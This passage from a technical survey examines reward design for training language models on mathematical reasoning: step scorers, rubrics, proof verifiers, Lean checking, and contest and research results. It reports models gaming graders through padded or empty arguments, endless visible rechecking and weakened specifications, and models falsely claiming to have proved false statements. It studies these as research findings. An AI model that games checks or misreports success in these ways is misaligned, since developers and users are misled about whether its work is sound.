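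Training on step scores can do more damage than using them in a search, because the model adapts to the scorer's mistakes. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME with step scores as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. Low accuracy is expected from such a small model, but a reliable scorer would have given it low scores. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the increase in reward to changes in style.

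The model exploited Skywork's scorer by writing elaborate but faulty arguments, and Qwen's by writing so little of substance that it avoided errors. Scoring a solution by its lowest step score encourages such short answers, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with the wrong problems. Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's mostly stayed high.

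A program can also score steps if it has a worked solution to compare them with. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, did this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also mixed it with an outcome reward:

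| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Accuracy (1,319 problems) | Valid reasoning (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | – |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% | – |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% | 40% |

According to the abstract, the steps-only reward improves both reasoning and accuracy, but in the paper's results, training with this reward produced valid reasoning least often. The reward gives separate credit for each calculation that matches one in the reference solution, whether or not the steps connect. It also partly checks the final answer, since the last reference calculation normally produces that answer.

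The 22% and 40% are only 10 and 18 solutions out of 45, so the difference could be due to chance. The gap between 10 and 27 is less likely to be due to chance. Still, a 10% weight on the answer is a small change to the reward for such a large effect, so variation between training runs may explain part of it.

### Marking solutions against a rubric

Mang and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write a rubric, or ten-point marking scheme, for each training problem. Each rubric had to target the kinds of flaw the team had found, such as generalising from a few cases, and accept any valid method. The team dropped problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference answer.

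Gemini then marked solutions of varying quality against these rubrics. Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter scorer to imitate the marks, first by example and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − |predicted mark − Gemini's mark|/10.

The scorer had an F1 score of 0.69 for finding flawed solutions with right answers, compared with 0.38 for a step-scoring model and 0.55 for a small model with a list of the flaws. But 17.6% of the right-answer solutions that it gave full marks were still flawed.

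Finally, they trained two copies of the same base model on the same 9,000 problems for 200 steps. One copy's reward was 1 or 0 for the answer, and the other's was the scorer's mark, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The results favour the rubric:

| | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024, verified pass@1024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
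| Ignored preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in harmless errors to longer solutions with more checking, which leave more room for slips.

Gemini wrote the rubrics and supplied the marks for the scorer, and it also judged whether solutions were sound for the verified pass@1024. The counts of flaws also leave out flawed solutions to which Gemini gave full marks. If rubric training produced more of those, it would lower the counts without removing the flaws.

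The solutions that people graded suggest a smaller improvement when split by model. Each model made four attempts at each of the same 165 or so problems. Annotators found flaws in 152 of the answer-only model's 403 right answers (38%) and 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%), a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement is clearer in the number of solutions that were both right and sound, which rose from 251 to 304, or from about 38% to 46% of all attempts.

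The same sample gives little reason to think that the rubric-trained model had learned to fool Gemini. Gemini accepted 8 of the answer-only model's 152 flawed solutions and 1 of the rubric-trained model's 153. It wrongly rejected solutions from both models about equally often. The annotators could consult language models, so their judgements were not fully independent. The sample also included few solutions to AIME problems.

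The large rise in verified pass@1024 is compatible with the modest change in the human-graded sample. If the chance that an attempt at a hard problem is both right and sound rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, verified pass@1024 rises from 19% to 87%, while ordinary accuracy barely changes. The rubric reward therefore seems to have widened the range of problems the model could solve soundly, while improving its typical solution much less.

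Other rubric rewards have been easier to exploit. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, studied a method that gives one rubric score to a whole solution. In 48.1% of its attempts on the 2025 AIME, the trained model kept rewriting and rechecking its own steps, often without finishing. The rubric gave credit for visible checking, so the model produced more of it.

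A single score also treats good and bad steps alike. Xie and colleagues examined about 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model. They found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with right answers, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with wrong answers. Their method has a judge link each rubric item to a step, and compares the scores for that step across the attempts in a group. Each token receives the usual GRPO advantage for the answer plus the normalised score of its step. In the 2^24 problem, the step that lists 10 as a divisor of 24 could then lose credit while the steps around it keep theirs.

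This method raised the share of 2025 AIME attempts with a right answer and only correct steps to 46.7%, from 34.5% with the single rubric score. It also cut the share of attempts that got stuck in endless rechecking to 26.5%. Xie and colleagues argue that a solution can no longer raise its overall advantage by gaming the rubric. But the step scores are still part of the advantage, so some incentive to game the rubric remains.

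### Grading proofs

A proof problem has no short answer to check, so a reward has to judge the argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model for this at DeepSeek. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had a model write solutions, and had experts grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a mostly sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The grading model, called the verifier, writes a list of objections and then a grade. If its grade is s′ and the experts' grade is s, it earns

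1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier rewarded only for its grade has the same weakness as a model trained only on final answers. It can correctly give a bad proof 0 but justify the grade by citing errors that do not exist. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes the same set-up, in which a verifier writes a long analysis but is rewarded only for its verdict.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses, then trained another model on those grades to judge whether the verifier's objections were real and justified its verdict. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this model's score raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its grades less accurate. The same model was used to measure the improvement, so the result is weaker evidence than new expert grading would be.

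The verifier then provided the reward for a proof-writing model, the generator. The generator had to write a proof and then grade it. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found the flaws. Their reward, for output in the right format, is

0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-grade) × (quality of the self-assessment).

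If the written self-assessment gets full marks for quality, the possible rewards include these:

| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a small reward for labeling a failed proof as failed and no reward for labeling it as correct. It gets the largest reward when it finds and fixes the errors before it finishes.

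As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running many analyses of each new proof and having the second check examine every objection several times. A proof got the lowest grade supported by enough confirmed objections, or a 1 if no objection was confirmed. This procedure entirely replaced the human experts in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. But a flaw that every analysis misses gets the label "complete", and the next verifier learns to accept it.

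The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates on which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. The model also used a lot of computing. For each hard problem, it began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then repeatedly took the best 64 proofs and revised each in eight ways, for up to 16 rounds, or about 8,000 revised proofs.

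These results are strong evidence that a learned proof grader can support training and search without the collapse that Tiwari and colleagues saw with step scores. They don't measure the grader's advantage over an outcome reward, because Shao and colleagues compared their model with other companies' models rather than with the same base model trained only on final answers.

### Proofs that a program can check

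Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already checked. A reward of 1 for an accepted proof depends only on the outcome, but here the outcome is whether the whole argument is valid.

The faulty solution to the 2^24 problem could not earn this reward. To include 10 in its list, the model would have to prove that 2^24 is a perfect tenth power, which is false. The model could still avoid the idea about divisors by testing every n from 2 to 24, which is sound but not the intended method. The chain of thought behind the proof can also be as muddled as before, since Lean checks only the finished proof.

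The weak point is the formal statement, because Lean checks that a proof establishes it, not that it means the same as the original problem. If someone translates the 2^24 problem and forgets the condition that n must exceed 1, the provable answer is 8 instead of 7. Contradictory conditions are worse because they make every claim provable. For example, no x satisfies 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, so a model that assumes this condition can validly prove anything about x. Lean would reject the condition as an unsupported step in a proof but accept it as an assumption in a theorem.

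Some of Lean's conventions also differ from ordinary mathematics. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a model writes its own formal statements and is rewarded for each one it proves, it earns the most reward by writing statements that are easy or have contradictory assumptions. Fixing the statements in advance removes that incentive, but someone still has to check that they match the original mathematics.

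Programming offers a close parallel. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains a model with a program verifier, which proves that code meets a written specification. A separate integrity audit can override the verifier's result. Without a safeguard like this, a model that can edit the specification could pass by weakening it. The verifier's output also shows why a proof failed, which gives the model more to learn from than a reward of 0 alone. Training raised the success rate on DafnyBench, a test of verified programming, from 66.1% to 93.5%.

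Formal checking can also help grade proofs written in natural language. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to provide step-by-step supervision when training models to check such proofs.

### Paying for reasoning only when the answer is right

Developers often want to reward both the answer and the reasoning. The simplest way is to add the two rewards, but then a model can earn reward for how its reasoning looks without solving the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the total reward was still rising at step 1,302 while accuracy was falling. Its remedy is a gate that gives the additional rewards only if the answer is correct.

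Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, tested a gate of this kind. A judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, gives the reasoning a score p from 1 to 5. The reward is

0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4) for a right answer, and 0 for a wrong one.

A right answer therefore gets 0.7 with the worst reasoning and 1 with good reasoning. This barely discourages lucky answers to hard problems. Suppose that one of eight solutions is right and well argued, another is right but gets the lowest score for its reasoning, and six are wrong. The GRPO advantages are +2.10 for the first, +1.30 for the second and −0.57 for each of the wrong ones, so training still strongly reinforces the lucky solution.

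The gate matters more on saturated problems. If all eight answers are right but only half are well argued, the gated reward gives the well-argued solutions an advantage of +1 and the others −1, instead of 0 for all eight. The gated reward can therefore keep improving the reasoning after accuracy has reached its maximum, as long as the judge can distinguish good reasoning from bad.

Tu, Li and Wen compared three versions of the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model:

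| Reward for reasoning | Accuracy | Problems solved, of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Only with a right answer | 45.65% | 21 |
| Some credit with a wrong answer | 41.30% | 19 |
| Added regardless of the answer | 39.13% | 18 |

The results fall in the expected order, but the gaps are only two and three problems. Without a gate, 34.2% of the wrong solutions got at least 3 out of 5 for their reasoning, which is more direct evidence that the judge could be misled. The test problems mostly ask for proofs, so the judge also decided whether the answer was right, by comparing it with a human solution. This makes the gate only as reliable as the judge. The gate also cannot stop a model from reaching the right answer by a shortcut and then writing reasoning that the judge scores highly.

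Extra credit for reasoning steps does not always help. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes training a model to recover from planted errors. The training at first used a language model to award partial credit for early steps, but a plain reward of 1 or −1 for the final answer worked better.

Yu and colleagues instead wanted the answer to depend on the written reasoning, so they supplemented the outcome reward with their score for either causal importance or sufficiency. They used no gate, so with equal weights, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning gets the same reward as a right answer with insufficient reasoning. Accuracy still stayed about the same as with ordinary training, and rewarding one score generally raised the other too.

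A model could inflate the sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version that first deletes any restatement of the question, and the improvement remained. The added rewards did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the model initially almost never succeeded. Neither score measures whether the reasoning is sound, so this method addresses reasoning written for show, but rubrics or proof grading are better suited to finding invalid steps.

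### The costs of grading

Grading the reasoning usually means running another model on every solution. Tu, Li and Wen needed about 5,700 calls to their judge for one run with only 105 training problems and 46 test problems. The rubrics also have to be written. Mang and colleagues used Gemini for this, and Xie and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare right and wrong solutions and turn the differences into rubrics. A small model can learn from a stronger one in this way, but the developers of the strongest models have no stronger grader to use.

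In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had the model being trained write its own rubrics, but a separate model checked whether solutions met them. They kept a rubric item only if meeting it had a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer. Compared with an outcome reward alone, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 34.8% to 37.5% on the 2024 AIME and from 32.5% to 33.3% on the 2025 AIME. A 4-billion-parameter model gained nothing on the 2024 test and 0.4 points on the 2025 test.

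Sheng and colleagues did not measure whether the reasoning was sound. Their filter does not guarantee that it is, because, like the outcome reward, it favours anything that correlates with right answers. Training also takes longer with this method because the model has to write rubrics as well as solutions.

Models can learn to exploit any learned grader, and how much harm this does depends partly on how common exploits are when training starts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes experiments with a flawed checker that accepted some exploits from the beginning. When exploits initially made up 10% of accepted solutions, correctness rose throughout the recorded training. At 30% it rose and later fell, and at 50% it fell from the start, even though the checker accepted more and more solutions in every case. A short run that goes well is therefore limited evidence that a grader is safe.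 Mang and colleagues trained for 200 steps, while the answer judge in Huang and colleagues' experiment failed after about 450.

Graders can also mark down sound solutions, especially unusual ones. The reward that Palandye and colleagues used gives no credit for a correct step that isn't in the reference solution. Mang and colleagues told Gemini to accept any valid method, but they warn that a fixed scorer may undervalue new kinds of valid reasoning as the model being trained improves.

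Stricter grading makes this worse. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. The verifier reached an F1 score of 82.1 out of 100, well above GPT-5.5's. If each reading independently had a 50% chance of catching a flaw, eight readings would catch it 99.6% of the time. But if each reading also had a 5% chance of rejecting a sound proof, eight readings would reject 34% of sound proofs. The readings come from the same model and share its blind spots, so they probably catch fewer flaws than this calculation suggests. An unfamiliar but valid method may also fail all eight times for the same reason. Lean avoids this problem because it accepts any valid proof, however unusual, once someone has written it out in full.

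## Did high answer scores hide a weakness in writing proofs?

Graders of proof contests give little credit for a right answer without an argument. These contests can therefore test whether a model reasons soundly, which a high AIME score only suggests. Leading models did very badly on this kind of test in spring 2025, but by autumn 2026, AI systems had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and proved major open theorems.

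### Six olympiad problems in 2025

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times and was told to include all steps of the proof. The four graders had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution out of 7, without seeing the model's chain of thought. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so the researchers wrote one that gave partial credit for real progress.

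The table gives average scores. The last column shows the totals when OpenAI's o3-mini did the marking, with the same scheme and a correct solution to refer to:

| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | All six (of 42) | All six, marked by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
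| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.5 | 0 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 19.5 |

The best model scored 30%, and seven of the 11 scored below 5%. Those seven made 168 attempts, and only one, by Grok 3 on Problem 1, earned full marks. Most of the points came from the two easiest problems, 1 and 4. Of the four best models, only Gemini-2.5-Pro was available before the problems became public, so the problems might have been in the other three models' training data.

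Some of the same models had excellent scores on answer-only tests. The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 but 4.8% on the USAMO. The May version scored 97.8% on MATH and 78.3% on the 2025 AIME in Tu and colleagues' tests, but 30% on the USAMO. The original R1 is the most informative case because DeepSeek has described its training, which rewarded final answers in mathematics and left out proof problems.

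### What went wrong in the proofs

Faulty logic was the most common failure. Models made unjustified leaps, or called a crucial step trivial and skipped it. They also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held, which often works when only the final answer is graded. The models generally calculated well, although the original R1 made more errors than the others.

Problem 5 shows how far apart an answer and a proof can be. It asks for every positive integer k such that

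(1/(n + 1)) · [C(n, 0)^k + C(n, 1)^k + … + C(n, n)^k]

is a whole number for every positive integer n. For n = 2 the expression is (1 + 2^k + 1)/3, which is whole only when k is even. The right answer, all even k, is therefore easy to guess from one small case, and an outcome reward would give that guess full credit. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7.

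QwQ worked out that even numbers satisfy the condition, but it assumed that the answer had to be a single whole number and put only "2" in the answer box. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that bases the reward on a boxed answer. This is plausible because most of the six problems have no final answer to box, yet many models boxed one anyway.

More worryingly, the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 on Problem 2. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck and colleagues found the same pattern. Models admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote 109 of those. An outcome reward gives a model no incentive to admit failure, but neither study tested whether the reward caused this pattern.

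### How much of the gap was difficulty

The fall from 97% to 5% exaggerates the weakness, because USAMO problems are also much harder than those on MATH-500 or the AIME. The research organisation Epoch AI rated AIME, USAMO and IMO problems on a single difficulty scale. Public models in 2025 solved more than 95% of problems rated up to 5, while GPT-5, the best of them, solved more than 67% of those rated 6 to 7.

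Comparing answer and proof scores is fairer when both come from the same problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* made this comparison and found that Gemini-2.5-Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy when its reasoning also had to be sound, so the difficulty of the USAMO problems must explain much of why it scored 24.5% there. o3 lost almost 30%, so its answer scores hid a greater weakness in writing proofs.

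Gemini-2.5-Pro also wrote correct proofs for almost 83% of a set of Putnam contest problems. Dekoninck and colleagues gave it the final answer where there was one, so it only had to supply the argument. Many of the corpus's problems were public, and seeing them in training may have helped. Even so, the model could clearly write proofs, at least for problems within its reach.

### From 30% to full marks

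Four months after the 2025 USAMO, two companies announced gold-medal scores at the IMO. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems perfectly, scoring 35 points out of 42. IMO coordinators marked its solutions by the same criteria as students' work. The system explored several approaches in parallel and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. According to Dawn (2025), OpenAI also announced 35 points for an experimental model, but had tested it independently of the IMO.

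The public models of the time were well behind, with none of those tested scoring more than 13 points, according to Tomorrow's World Today. But Huang and Yang soon reached the gold-medal level with public models by having them repeatedly check and revise their proofs. This supports Epoch AI's view that models such as o3-mini already had much of the necessary ability in March 2025, and that the summer's results came from making better use of it.

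These are the main results since then, with the 2025 scores for comparison:

| Contest | System | Score | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 30% | Human experts |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 83% | IMO officials |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95% | Three AI models |
| USAMO 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | Three AI models |
| USAMO 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | Three AI models |
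| USAMO 2026 | Step-3.5-Flash, an open model | 45% | Three AI models |
| IMO 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 100% | IMO officials |
| IMO 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 100% | IMO officials |
| IMO 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron system | 71% | IMO officials |

The 2026 USAMO scores come from MathArena, as reported by Enterprise DNA. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports the two perfect IMO scores and adds that only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the IMO problems to four other models and reported 42 out of 42 for each. Proof scores at this level no longer lag behind the 97% to 99% that leading models get on the AIME.

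### Proofs that other models marked

Scores from AI graders need some caution. When o3-mini marked the 2025 USAMO solutions, it gave its own work 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human graders. Newer graders are better but still imperfect. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the same six problems and added errors that should lower the score by a set number of points. Two experts then marked the 48 flawed solutions, giving the same mark 58% of the time and marks within one point of each other 85% of the time.

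The experts scored 0.76 on a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and large disagreements count for more. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the experts that well, so GPT-5.4's exact score of 95% is less certain than a score from human graders would be. But lenient marking is unlikely to explain the whole rise since 2025. Even o3-mini's most generous total in *Proof or Bluff?* was 57%, and the official IMO results show a similar improvement.

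Nvidia's IMO entry shows how AI graders can fail together. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from three versions of one large model. For each problem, the three versions wrote 384 proofs. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. If no proof passed, the system revised the best ones using the judges' criticisms, making 192 new attempts per round for up to eight rounds. It then used a larger set of judgements to choose which proof to submit.

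The system earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, for a total of 30, just above the gold-medal cutoff of 29. Its own verifiers estimated about 32, as did a separate jury of models that marked the proofs afterwards. Both gave too much credit on the same two problems. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models missed the same kinds of errors, so adding more judges of the same kind might not have caught them.

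The run generated 2.31 billion tokens. A medal won this way shows that a system can find and recognise a sound proof, but not that its attempts are usually sound. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being sound and the attempts are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 384 is sound. The score then depends heavily on picking out a sound one.

### Research problems

Contest problems have known solutions and can usually be solved with familiar techniques. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on unpublished problems from research. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports the June results of the project's second round, which had ten problems. Paid experts met at Harvard for two days to mark the proofs. They passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, which is roughly the standard a journal uses to accept a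 paper with minor revisions. Some proofs were borderline, so the scores are ranges.

The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got six or seven of the ten right, while ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five. The winning system was built on the same ChatGPT model but could consult other companies' models when it got stuck, so how a system organises its attempts and checks mattered.

The graders also found serious faults. Many proofs lacked citations to earlier work, which Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, compared to plagiarism. Experts had to sift through a great deal of worthless text from the systems. Some attempts cost almost $1,000 and still ended in a wrong answer. Success could come as much from persistence as from insight. In one case, the system carried out a method that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

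Four months later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give these figures:

| | Share of the 372 problems |
|---|---|
| Fully solved, by OpenAI's count | 63% |
| Special cases solved | 27% |
| Complete proof in Lean | 42% |
| Result is a counterexample | 21% |
| Proof repaired by 10 October | 3.8% (14) |
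| Proof withdrawn by 10 October | 0.8% (3) |

About 156 problems (42%) have complete Lean proofs, which are the strongest evidence here of sound reasoning. The repairs and withdrawals came within four days of the release, which is too soon to establish a final error rate for the rest. Repairs are also common in human research.

One of the Lean-checked results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which excludes a quarter of the strip in which they could lie. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin region whose width shrinks towards zero. The paper runs to 199 pages, but the statement that Lean checked takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of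 the zeta function, so it is unlikely to mean something other than what was intended.

The release also settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the release, so an error in either could undermine it.

A model can't produce a valid 199-page proof by reaching a right answer through unsound steps. These results show that language models could reason beyond the level at which answer scores saturated, but not how often their attempts are sound. The published results cover about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed. An average result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, although the zeta-function proof did not come from the standard procedure and probably needed much more.

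### False claims of proof

The tendency to claim success after failing has also declined in the best models, though unevenly. Dekoninck and colleagues at MathArena now ask models to prove statements that recent research papers have shown to be false. A response gets 0 points for claiming a proof, 1 for changing the statement without saying so, 2 for admitting a change or a failure, and 3 for recognising that the statement is false. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%.

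On the August 2026 set, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement in 168 responses. It recognised 77 of the statements as false and said it could not prove the other 91. The table gives later results for other models, alongside final-answer questions and proofs in Lean, which MathArena also draws from recent papers:

| Model | Final answers (October) | False statements (October) | Lean proofs (September) |
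|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |

Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5.5 have similar final-answer scores but behave very differently when a statement is false. Gemini averaged only 39.8% on false statements, so at least 40% of its responses must have scored 0 or 1, mostly for claiming to prove the statement or an altered version of it. Yet it proved slightly more theorems in Lean than GPT-6.1 Sol. The low average therefore reflects unreliable claims more than an inability to write proofs, and this problem can't be detected from Gemini's final-answer score.

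All the models have low Lean scores, but a model can produce a sound argument in ordinary language and still fail to write it in Lean. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, the best specialised Lean model solved less than 19% of the Putnam problems, far fewer than Gemini-2.5-Pro solved in ordinary language.

### What trained the successful systems

The published evidence does not show that answer-only training alone produced the improvement since 2025. Google says only that it used "novel reinforcement learning techniques" with data that included theorem proving, and that it gave the model a collection of good solutions and general hints for IMO problems. OpenAI's October release includes the prompts for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues do not describe any training rewards.

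The two developers that have published their methods, DeepSeek and Nvidia, both rewarded whole proofs. Nvidia largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2, in which a trained verifier grades each proof, but dropped the extra reward for accurate self-assessment. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek say they adopted this approach because models trained with answer rewards had saturated AIME and HMMT but still often wrote invalid proofs and judged them to be valid. No published comparison separates the effect of the new reward from the effects of a stronger base model and heavier search.

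Smaller open models may still have the weakness in writing proofs that *Proof or Bluff?* found. On MathArena's false statements, no open model has scored higher than it would by always declining. A high answer score, such as VibeThinker-3B's 94.3% on the 2026 AIME, does not rule out this weakness, because the original DeepSeek-R1 had similarly strong results on answer-only tests when it scored 2 points out of 42 on the USAMO.
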